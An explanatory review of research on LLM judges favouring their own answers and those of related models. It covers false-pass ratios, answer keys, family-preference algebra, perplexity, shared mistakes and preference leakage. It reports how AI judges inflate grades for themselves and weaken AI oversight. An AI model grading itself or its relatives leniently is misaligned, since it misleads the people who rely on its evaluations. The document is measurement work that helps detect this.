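GPT-5 has by far the largest ratio, but Maverick gave itself more than three times as much extra credit. GPT-5's ratio is so high largely because it almost never passed another developer's failing program. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. GPT-5's programs actually passed about 94% of the tests, and those of the runner-up, GPT-oss-120B, passed about 90%. Two points of extra credit would not have changed that order, though they could change the order of two models of nearly equal skill.

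However, frontier models will often face hard tests, because easy ones don't distinguish between them. If a model with GPT-5's false-pass rates failed half the tests instead of 6%, the same bias would amount to 18 points. That assumes the rates would stay the same on harder problems, which nobody has shown.

### Are the judge's own mistakes harder to spot?

Strong programmers tend to make subtle mistakes. If GPT-5's failing programs look almost right while a weak model's are plainly broken, GPT-5 would wrongly pass more of its own even if it judged every program the same way.

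To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by the 12 judges' average accuracy in grading them, and recalculated the ratio within each group. The strong models' failures were indeed harder to judge. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs on which the judges averaged less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. But GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 among programs graded with 50% to 70% accuracy, and 7 among those graded with 70% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio also stayed above 1, ranging from 1.3 to 2.8. The result for GPT-oss-120B was less clear, because its ratio fell to 1.1 among programs graded with 50% to 60% accuracy but was 7.4 among those graded with 80% to 90%.

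GPT-5 passed none of its own failed programs where average accuracy was between 80% and 90%. All of its false passes were on programs that were also difficult for other judges.

A second control compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only the tests that both programs failed. GPT-5 wrongly marked its own program as passing 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's and 12 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. Each comparison used only 200 to 250 tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but all three are well above 1.

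These controls rule out the simplest version of the objection, but not a blind spot that GPT-5 has both as programmer and as judge. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and if GPT-5 misread the problem when it wrote its program, it may well misread it again when it grades. The average accuracy of 12 judges, most of them much weaker, is a poor guide to which mistakes GPT-5 will miss. Roytburg and colleagues' swap-in control would come closer to ruling out this blind spot if the substitute made the same mistake.

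### Medical criteria

HealthBench has more room for taste, since its criteria cover matters such as tone as well as accuracy. For want of an oracle, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family. They then built a matrix of every judge's treatment of every candidate in two steps:

1. Subtract the panel's score for the candidate from the judge's score, on a 100-point scale.
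2. Subtract the judge's average difference over all 12 candidates, to allow for its general leniency.

GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points above this baseline, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points above it. But five of the 12 judges scored themselves below their own baseline, including GPT-oss-120B (−1.1) and Gemma 3 12B (−2.1). The Llama judges' false-pass ratios were also well below 1. For example, Maverick passed 17% of its own failures and 24% of those of unrelated models.

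The second step doesn't remove leniency completely. A lenient judge gives more undeserved credit to weak candidates because they fail more criteria, so after the subtraction it seems to favour them and penalise strong ones. For example, Gemma 3 12B scored the two Llama models, the weakest candidates, more than 5 points above its baseline and GPT-5, the strongest, 8 points below it. This probably explains how Llama 4 Scout could have a ratio of 0.80 and still give itself 2.6 points in the matrix.

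It is safer to compare a judge's rating of itself with the ratings other judges gave the same model. The most any other judge gave Gemma 3 4B was 4.9 points above baseline, which leaves about 6 of the 10.9 points specific to Gemma 3 4B's own judgment. The most any other judge gave GPT-5 was 1.9 points, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves a little under 3 of the 4.6 points, still enough to matter between close competitors.

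These figures all depend on the panel, which can be wrong and includes a member of each judge's family. When Pombal and colleagues removed that member, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. The other judges' ratios barely changed.

A statistical model was fitted to about 212,000 verdicts on criteria where a judge could give undeserved credit. It estimated how much more likely a judge was to give that credit to its own answer, and how this varied by type of criterion. Grading its own answer raised a judge's odds of giving undeserved credit 6.5 times as much on communication criteria as on criteria with no theme label, and about twice as much on emergency referrals and global health. The communication figure is very imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 38.

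Judges were also more biased on negative criteria, which describe a fault such as being too wordy. On these criteria, a judge gives undeserved credit by overlooking the fault. The difference in odds was only 8%, so rewriting negative criteria as positive ones would probably help little. Criterion length made no clear difference.

Broad criteria may not reduce self-preference at all. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the judges scored each medical answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness before ranking the answers. When the researchers removed these criteria for a sample of 100 questions, the average rank bias was 1.26 places, against 1.22 with them. A judge's own preferences can still affect what it counts as a useful or complete answer.

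The scores in that experiment were also a poor measure of favouritism. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, yet ranked them 2.2 places higher. A judge that scores all answers strictly can give its own low marks and still rank them first.

### Judges that hold the answer key

A judge with an answer key mostly has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and judges are usually good at this. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, used GPT-5 as the judge, with the correct answers in its prompt. On 70,431 answers to questions with whole-number solutions, GPT-5 agreed with a rule-based checker 99.3% of the time. It was too lenient in 0.5% of cases and too strict in 0.2%.

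Longer answers are harder to match against an answer key. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers, and people checked the results. People marked 28.0% of the answers wrong, and the judge passed 3.2% of those. But it failed 15% of the answers that people marked right, often because the answers were underspecified.

If a judge rarely passes wrong answers, favouring its own wrong answers can distort scores only slightly. For example, if 28% of each model's answers are wrong and the judge passes 6% of its own wrong answers but 3% of a rival's, false passes add about 0.8 percentage points more to its own score than to the rival's. A judge could also favour itself by failing fewer of its own right answers than of a rival's, which may be the larger risk with a strict judge.

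Few studies have directly checked for self-preference when the judge has fixed criteria or an answer key. The best is *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026), which tested about 120 models on what teachers of early reading need to know about English and Kiswahili. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash graded the short answers against a list of accepted answers, with instructions to allow only differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing. The researchers counted a judge as lenient when it passed an answer that both other judges failed. They then compared how often each judge was lenient towards its own developer's models and towards other developers' models.

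The study found "no meaningful self-preference effect" in either language but gave no figure for its size. All three judges agreed on 97% of the Kiswahili answers and 92% of the English ones, which left little room for such an effect. The method would also miss any mistake that two or more judges shared.

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with older judges, including GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. It reports no significant self-preference and attributes this to the reference answers. It also found that, with the key, a model could often correctly grade answers to questions it had gotten wrong itself. This is encouraging because those questions are where harmful self-preference can occur.

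A reference helps less when many different answers are acceptable. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that can process images write captions for 4,500 pictures and score all the captions, once with human-written captions as a reference and once without. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each candidate's quality, they measured how many standard deviations higher each judge scored its own captions than the average judge did. All 12 judges favoured their own captions, both with and without the reference.

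References lowered the self-preference figure for GPT-4o from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised it for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1.84 to 2.64. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini gave itself more extra points. If references bring the other judges' scores closer together, the standard deviation shrinks, and the same number of extra points produces a higher figure. The experiment still shows that a reference alone does not always prevent self-preference in open-ended work.

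### Overruling the key

An answer key also only works if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) by replacing correct keys with wrong ones. For example, if the correct answer to a question about a goalkeeper was Gianluigi Buffon, the altered key might name an unrelated person. They told the judge to grade against the key, so it should have passed an answer that gave the unrelated name and failed one that gave Buffon.

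Many of the 13 judges didn't stick to the answer key when it was wrong. On science questions with randomly chosen wrong keys, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drops were smaller when the wrong key was plausible. The most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the altered key. Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased it to 66.

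This suggests that self-preference could persist even when the judge has an answer key. A judge that relies on its own knowledge over the key might accept its own wrong answers, and those of related models that make the same mistakes. Another result from Lee and colleagues counts against this. They had a judge grade answers to questions it had answered wrongly, once with the true key and once with its own wrong answer as the key. Its accuracy was nearly the same in both cases. If it had favored its own wrong answers, it would have been less accurate with the true key.

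Judges may be less confident on such questions and so more likely to accept the key. That would fit another finding, that judges followed altered keys more often on fast-changing facts, which they are less likely to know well. But this experiment used sentences written for the test as answers, so it can't show how a judge treats its own wording or reasoning.

A judge that follows an answer key exactly will still reproduce the key's flaws. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges given only reference answers tend to mark down correct answers that the references omit. If one developer's model drafted the key, the omissions could favour that model even if the judge is unbiased.

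Researchers differ in how much they trust an answer key to prevent self-preference. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam and gave the verified answers to two judges that were not among the models tested. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) instead had each model grade its own answers against the reference answers, called this a known limitation, and rescored the answers with an outside judge as a check.

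No published study appears to have directly tested whether judges more often accept an answer that contradicts the key when it comes from themselves or their model family. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving a judge the correct key, its own wrong answers and an unrelated model's answers with the same mistakes, then counting how often it accepts each.

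## Preference for models of the same family

Never letting a model grade its own answers rules out self-preference, but a judge may still favour other models from its own family. For example, Google's Gemma 2 27B might favour answers from Gemma 2 9B. Detecting this preference requires comparing the judge's scores with those of other judges. Otherwise, a judge will look biased if the other models in its family are strong and fair if they are weak.

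### Comparing judges rather than candidates

Awuni and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how large this error can be. They used four families of open models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge and one answer to each of 194 open-ended prompts. For each prompt, all four judges compared the six possible pairs of answers in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. The researchers also tried a fifth family, Falcon, but left it out because its judge declared a tie 88.5% of the time.

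The answer the judge picks gets one point, and each answer gets half a point in a tie. Awuni and colleagues averaged the points from the two answer orders, so each answer also gets half a point if the judge picks a different winner when the answers swap places. A judge's support for a family is the average number of points it gives that family's answers.

One simple way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620. Each comparison is worth exactly one point, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2, and the other three families averaged (2 − 0.620) ÷ 3 = 0.460. The gap of 0.160 makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased. By the same calculation, the Yi judge looks fair, because it gave its own family 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501.

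Both impressions are wrong, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest. The other three judges gave Qwen 0.544 and Yi only 0.421. To measure family preference, one has to hold the candidate fixed and compare judges:

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Family preference | Misleading gap (one judge, own family minus others) |
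|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

(The Llama figures differ by 0.001 because of rounding.) The Qwen and Yi judges have the same family preference, 7.6 percentage points, and the Gemma judge has the largest.

A little algebra shows where the misleading gap comes from. Awuni and colleagues write the support that judge j gives candidate family c as

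support = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

Here b is the family's general strength, and γ is whatever this particular judge adds or takes away. The strengths sum to zero over the four families, and the γ terms sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate. If a family's own judge adds γ, the other three judges must therefore average −γ/3. This gives two results:

own judge minus other judges, same candidate = γ + γ/3 = (4/3)γ

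own family minus other families, same judge = (4/3)(b + γ)

Only the second contains b, which measures general strength. For Qwen, b is 0.063 and γ, the judge's preference, is 0.057, so general strength contributes 0.084 of the 0.160 gap. For Yi, b is −0.060 and γ is also 0.057, so the weakness of Yi's answers almost exactly cancels the judge's preference for them.

As a check, the researchers estimated each family's ability with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every candidate a strength that predicts how often it wins. The misleading gap correlated with ability at 0.95, and the corrected measure at −0.24. These correlations are very imprecise because they cover only four families, but the algebra doesn't depend on them.

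Averaged over the four families, a candidate scored 0.551 with its own family's judge and 0.483 with the others. Awuni and colleagues report the difference as 6.7 points. This is more than a judge adds for models in its own family, because a judge that favours its own family has to take points from the rest. With no family preference, both averages would be 0.5, so judges added about 5 points for their own family and the other judges took away the remaining 1.7.

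### How firm the 6.7 points are

The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure is 5.3 to 8.4 points. The intervals for Gemma, Qwen and Yi all have lower bounds of 5 points or higher, while Llama's is 0.7 to 6.0, so the evidence for Llama is much weaker.

To check the result against human opinion, three researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Awuni and colleagues excluded one of the three, whose labels barely agreed with the others', under criteria they had set beforehand. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of those had usable verdicts from all four judges. On these pairs, the odds that a judge supported a candidate were about 45% higher when the two belonged to the same family. The figure was about 47% after adjusting for which answer the two researchers preferred.

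The design nearly guarantees this result, so it isn't strong confirmation. In every pair, one of the four judges is related to the better answer and another to the worse one. Good answers therefore have no more related judges than bad ones, so differences in answer quality can't account for the family effect. The same applies to controls such as the candidates' Bradley–Terry strengths, which also left the estimate almost unchanged.

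The balance strengthens the experiment because it rules out the explanation that judges favor related models only when those models write better answers. A judge could still detect real merits in a related model's answer that other judges miss. One could test this by taking the pairs on which the related judge disagrees with the unrelated ones and checking which verdict people agree with. Awuni and colleagues do not report that comparison, and their human labels would be a weak basis for it because the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs.

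The size of the effect depends a good deal on the choices that go into measuring it. The researchers recalculated it in 72 ways, varying the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. Every result was positive, but they ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, with a median of 10.5. Some of the individual checks show what moves the number:

| Version | Overall family preference |
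|---|---|
| Main result | 6.7 points |
| Small judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) | 4.6 |
| Prompts from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval only | 7.7 |
| Prompts from WildBench, a set of real user requests, only | 3.9 |
| Without the Qwen judge | 3.7 |
| Without any one of the other judges | 7.1 to 9.1 |
| Only pairs with the same winner in both orders | 21.1 |

The last figure, 21.1, is so high because it excludes pairs where changing the order of the answers changed the winner. Each answer in those pairs gets half a point, so they can't show a preference. But 21.1 isn't a better estimate, because the remaining pairs come disproportionately from judges less affected by answer order, such as Qwen.

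Awuni and colleagues had compressed the judges to save memory. They also reran part of the experiment without compression and got 6.6 points, close to the main result of 6.7. The match is partly luck, because the main result comes from the large judges, while the rerun used the small judges and about a third of the prompts. With compression, the result for the small judges was 4.6 points.

The experiment may also not have completely excluded self-preference. The paper states that no judge graded its own answers, but the large and small judges graded the same answers, and each family had only one model of each size. If those models also wrote the answers, at least one of the two sets of judges must have graded some of its own. The same-family preference appears with both sets, so self-preference is unlikely to explain all of it, but it could explain some.

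The researchers compared the 6.7-point effect with the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval leaderboard. It was larger than eight of the nine gaps, whose median was 1.09 points, so it is large by the standards people use to separate leading models. This doesn't show that family preference would reorder the leaderboard, which measures something different (win rates against a single baseline model).

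### Other families

This experiment used four families of open models and only open-ended prompts. For GPT and Claude, the best evidence comes from Spiliopoulou and colleagues, whose equation estimates family preference separately from self-preference.

GPT and Claude judges both scored other models in their own family higher than the human scores would predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, did this for both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no such preference. The findings for GPT and Claude passed the same checks as the self-preference results, and they remained when the researchers removed the two weakest models. However, each family contained only two or three models. The Llama result comes from Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B grading each other.

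*League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows a large difference between model families, but it largely disappears on inspection. Eight models set one another programming problems, solved them and graded the solutions out of 100 using a reference answer. No model graded its own work. The three OpenAI models gave one another an average of 79.9 and other developers' models 70.9, a gap of 9 points. The gap for the two DeepSeek models was 0.85 points.

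These gaps are the misleading kind, since they compare different candidates under the same judges. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's answers may simply have been better. Their published averages make it possible to calculate what the other judges gave the same answers:

| Judges | Answers from | Average from these judges | Average from all other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
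| OpenAI | OpenAI | 79.9 | 76.5 | +3.4 |
| OpenAI | Other developers | 70.9 | 69.5 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 68.8 | 73.2 | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek | Other developers | 67.9 | 75.0 | −7.1 |

The differences are calculated from unrounded averages. Most of OpenAI's 9 points reflected better answers, because the other judges also scored OpenAI's answers well above the rest. The OpenAI judges were slightly lenient with all models, while the DeepSeek judges were strict with all models, though less so with each other's answers. Subtracting this general leniency or strictness leaves a family preference of about 2 points for OpenAI and 2.6 for DeepSeek.

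So the family that looked unbiased has a slightly stronger measured preference for its own models than the one that looked biased. Neither figure is precise, because there were only 40 problems and the DeepSeek models graded each other's answers just 70 times. The data can't show which family has the stronger preference, and may not show that either has one.

Koyama and colleagues found weaker evidence of family preference among Qwen-based models that judged image captions. Four of the 12 models in their study were built on a Qwen language model, including Qwen2.5-VL, from Alibaba, and Molmo, from the Allen Institute for AI. "Family" here means a shared base model rather than a shared developer. After adjustment for the judges' strictness and the captions' quality, nine of the 12 scores that these four models gave one another were above what the average judge gave. A fair coin would come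 up heads at least nine times in 12 about 7% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Koyama and colleagues found a clearer case in LLaVA-1.5, an open image model. It scored two successors that inherit parts of its training pipeline 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations higher than the average judge did. But they also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers. A judge can favour another model for reasons other than a shared developer, so a high score between related models isn't enough to show a family effect.

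### When judges read the criteria differently

Family effects can look large on individual criteria but small on average. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, asked judges which of two answers showed more of a given trait, such as politeness or humour. They compared ten GPT, Claude and Gemini models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts and 40 traits, scoring each model on each trait from −1 (much less than GPT-4o) to 1 (much more). Gemini 2.5 Flash was the main judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated the judgements as a check.

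The GPT models served as a baseline because they were related to neither judge. On politeness, for example, the Gemini judge scored the Gemini models 0.40 higher than the Claude judge did. But it also scored the GPT models 0.30 higher, which suggests that it mostly scored politeness more generously. Only the remaining 0.10 depends on the model family.

Averaged over all 40 traits, this remainder was 0.025 for the Gemini models and 0.016 for the Claude models, both in the direction of the related judge. These averages are small because much larger differences on individual traits cancel out. Ignoring direction, the typical size was 0.11 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude, and the largest was 0.54, for giving conclusions without full reasoning.

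A higher score on that trait hardly counts in a model's favour, so it is difficult to treat these numbers as family preference. Findeis and colleagues note that the two judges may understand a trait differently, in a way that happens to match one family's style. On factual correctness, the trait closest to a grade for quality, the Claude judge favoured the Claude models by 0.10, while the Gemini judge showed no preference for the Gemini models (−0.01).

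*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family when the judges had reference answers. The Gemini judge was relatively more generous to GPT-5.4 than to Gemini when scoring descriptions of a circuit's parts. The pattern reversed when the judges assessed whether the model had worked out what the whole circuit does. The GPT judge passed 73% of GPT-5.4's answers and 85% of Gemini's, while the Gemini judge passed 67% of GPT-5.4's and 90% of Gemini's. With 84 circuits, each judge passed only about four or five more of its own family's answers than the other judge did.

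Both judges were also candidates in that study, so it provides more evidence about self-preference than about family preference. The literacy benchmark by Lelièvre and colleagues is a better test of family preference because it included many models from the judges' own developers. It also found no meaningful effect.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how much freedom the judge has. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges usually had to pick a winner, often between answers that even people found hard to tell apart. A slight preference for familiar text can decide such a comparison. This preference has less effect when the judge gives nearly every answer a high score, and less still when the judge only has to check a short answer against an answer key.

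The Llama results show how hard it is to compare the studies. Awuni and colleagues found a preference of 3.4 points in a Llama 3.1 judge, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues found none in two Llama 3 judges. Besides using different versions of Llama, the studies differed in whether they asked for comparisons or scores and in whether they relied on other judges or people to measure quality. Both results could be correct. They could also reflect the same small preference, since the interval in the first study extends down to 0.7 points, and an effect that small would be easy to miss with only two Llama models.

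The preference can vary even between judges from the same family. In the uncompressed rerun with small judges, Gemma's preference rose from 8.4 to 11.5 points, while Qwen's fell from 7.6 to 3.7, with an interval that just includes zero. An estimate for one model is therefore a poor guide to other models in its family, and a worse one to later generations.

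## Why judges favour themselves and their relatives

In most of these experiments the judge saw no model names, so whatever led it to favour its own answers or a relative's must have been in the text. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. The judge may recognise its own writing, or it may find that writing more predictable than other text. It may make the same mistakes as the candidate and so fail to notice them. Or the candidate may have been trained on text the judge wrote, and picked up features that the judge rewards. These explanations overlap and none has decisive support, but they call for different remedies.

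### Recognising one's own writing

The best-known test of self-recognition is in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 7B summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other two models and of human writers, picking the better summary in one task and the one it had written in the other. GPT-4 identified its own work 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones, but not from those of the GPT models.

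The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. Training on one collection had the same effect on the other. Better summaries are unlikely to explain the increase, because judges slightly preferred the summaries written before the training, giving the later ones an average of 46%.

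One of the controls makes it doubtful that recognition causes the preference. Panickssery and colleagues also trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, picking the one with more vowels or always answering "1". These models fell on the same straight line relating recognition to preference. The researchers took this as a sign that the training procedure had not created the link artificially. But the result would also make sense if training made a model more confident in all its choices. If the model already leans towards its own summary in both tasks for some other reason, such as familiar phrasing, extra confidence will raise both scores without either causing the other.

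The study had no independent measure of quality either. But when two models judged the same pairs, the shares of wins they gave themselves added up to more than 100%, so at least one must have overrated its own output. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't prove the cause.

In a smaller experiment, each summary was labelled with its source, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. There was no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2. This is a good reason to hide source labels from a judge, but it doesn't show that a judge recognises its own text without them.

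Later work found less self-preference for self-recognition to explain. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, which replaces the judge's own losing answer with another model's, to the same two collections. GPT-3.5 voted for its own losing summaries about half the time, but for other models' losing summaries about 20 percentage points more often. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on both collections. The other models' summaries may have been better, but the results still remove the evidence of self-preference in the ordinary versions of both models, on the task that made self-recognition a popular explanation. Roytburg and colleagues did not test the models that had been given recognition training.

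### Familiar text

A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can use the same probabilities to measure how predictable any other text is to that model. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = 1 ÷ the typical probability that the model gives to each token of the text

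The typical probability is a geometric mean. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the next a probability of 0.125, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25, and the perplexity is 1/0.25 = 4. On average, the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because models tend to generate likely tokens. A judge that scores predictable text higher will therefore tend to favour its own text.

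*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested this idea on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. It first measured self-preference in eight judges from 2023 and found the most in GPT-4, which agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Noise in the votes may account for part of that gap. Voters chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, and when one model is usually better, a vote for the other is more likely to be a mistake.

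The researchers then sorted pairs of answers by how much they differed in perplexity, and compared the judges' choices with the voters'. Four of the six open judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than the voters did, and so did later Llama models. The researchers also separated the pairs that included one of the judge's own answers from the pairs that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own answer about as often as they chose another model's, so authorship seemed to have little effect beyond that of predictability.

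However, Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge whose bias most needed explaining. Their results also include evidence that favouring predictable text is evidently not enough to produce self-preference. The open model oasst-pythia-12b slightly underrated its own answers, even though its own text was more predictable to it than other models' text and it favoured predictable text more than voters did.

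Awuni and colleagues extended the idea to model families. They measured the average log-probability per token that the judge gave to the first 400 characters of each answer. It was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, equivalent to typical token probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25. Each token was therefore about twice as predictable to the judge when the text came from its own family.

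They next added this measure to a regression that already controlled for the candidates' strength, style and answer length. Before the addition, the odds that a judge supported a candidate were 35% higher when the two belonged to the same family. Adding the measure reduced this to 12%, which was still statistically significant. The family coefficient, in log-odds, fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

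This doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a new variable is added, even if that variable explains nothing about the old one. Shared training data could also separately make a relative's text more predictable and more appealing to the judge. And predictable text may sometimes be better, because it is clearer or more fluent. Awuni and colleagues make these points and suggest an experiment that varies predictability while holding quality constant. A broader measure of the texts' similarity in meaning and style did not predict the judges' choices.

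Pombal and colleagues found little link between perplexity and self-preference when judges graded against fixed criteria. The grading format may explain why. Familiar phrasing can determine which of two good answers wins a comparison, but it should matter less when the judge has to decide whether a program passes a test. Shared mistakes are a more plausible explanation for self-preference in that kind of grading.

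### Shared mistakes

A judge with no answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. If it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will probably mark "Sydney" correct and "Canberra" wrong.

The effect on scores can be large. Suppose a judge and two candidates each answer 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, with five options per question. The judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own. Candidate A tends to make the same mistakes as the judge, while candidate B's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

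| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and candidate both right | 50 | 36 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 24 | 4 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 6 | 12 |
| Only one of them right | 20 | 48 |
| Score from the judge | 74% | 40% |
| True score | 60% | 60% |

The judge passes 24 of A's 40 wrong answers but only 4 of B's 40, so the false-pass rates are 60% and 10%. It also fails 24 of B's right answers but only 10 of A's. Two equally good candidates end up 34 points apart, although the judge has no style preference and no information about who wrote each answer. Real judges do more than compare answers with their own, so the effect in practice should be smaller.

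Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this kind of similarity, called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ and questions with k options, chance agreement is

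a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (k − 1)

In the example this is 0.36 + 0.16 ÷ 4 = 0.40. Candidate B agrees with the judge on 40% of questions, so its CAPA is 0. Candidate A agrees on 74%, so its CAPA is (0.74 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60 = 0.57. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options instead of its final choice. If one model splits 51 to 49 between two options and another splits 49 to 51, they count as agreeing about half the time, whereas their final answers alone would count as complete disagreement.

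Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and 39 candidates on 8,707 difficult questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Each candidate answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words without seeing the options. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each candidate's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges marked the other answers right or wrong without an answer key.

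Judges gave more passes to candidates that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and pass rate. Much of this preference is deserved, because better candidates tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 (for Llama 3.3 70B) to 0.65 (for Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma 2 judges). Squaring these figures shows that similarity accounts for about 12% to 42% of the variation in pass rates that accuracy leaves unexplained. The effect was generally greater for small judges.

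Qwen2.5-72B may have favoured its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B. It passed 71% of that model's answers and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. But some of that lead may be deserved, because the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 chat models did unusually well for their multiple-choice scores when a panel of five judges with the right answers graded the free-form responses. The panel included two Qwen models, so its grades aren't entirely independent. Since the researchers controlled only for multiple-choice accuracy, differences in free-form performance that it doesn't capture could also inflate the correlations for other judges.

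Goel and colleagues say they have shown only a correlation. To show causation, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without changing its abilities, which nobody knows how to do well. The mechanism is still plausible, because a judge without an answer key can hardly avoid favouring answers that match its own. In the worked example, the judge's score for a candidate is the rate at which the two agree.

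Using a judge from another developer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. These models date from early 2025 or before, and the comparison used only multiple-choice questions. If the trend has continued, an outside judge is a weaker safeguard among today's best models than it was among older ones.

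### Preference leakage

Developers often train a model on answers that a stronger model wrote. A candidate can therefore acquire a judge's habits even when the two have different developers and different designs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named the resulting bias and described three ways in which a judge can be related to the teacher, the model that wrote the training answers:

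- **Same model.** The judge is the teacher.
- **Inheritance.** One of them descends from the other, through further training or through training on its output.
- **Same family.** Both belong to one developer's line, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

In the main experiment, three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each teacher's answers. They used versions of these student models without chat training, to avoid traits learned from other models. The teachers then judged the students in pairs on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

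The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 62% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and in 38% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under GPT-4o is 24% above that. Gemini's student also wins 62% under Gemini and 38% under GPT-4o, so its result is the same. The score is the mean of the two results, 24%. For evenly matched students, the score equals the gap between the judges in percentage points, but it is larger than the gap if one student is stronger. For example, if GPT-4o's student wins 80% under GPT-4o and 70% under Gemini, the gap is 10 points and the score is about 13%.

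The table shows the results for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over both sets of questions.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Preference leakage score |
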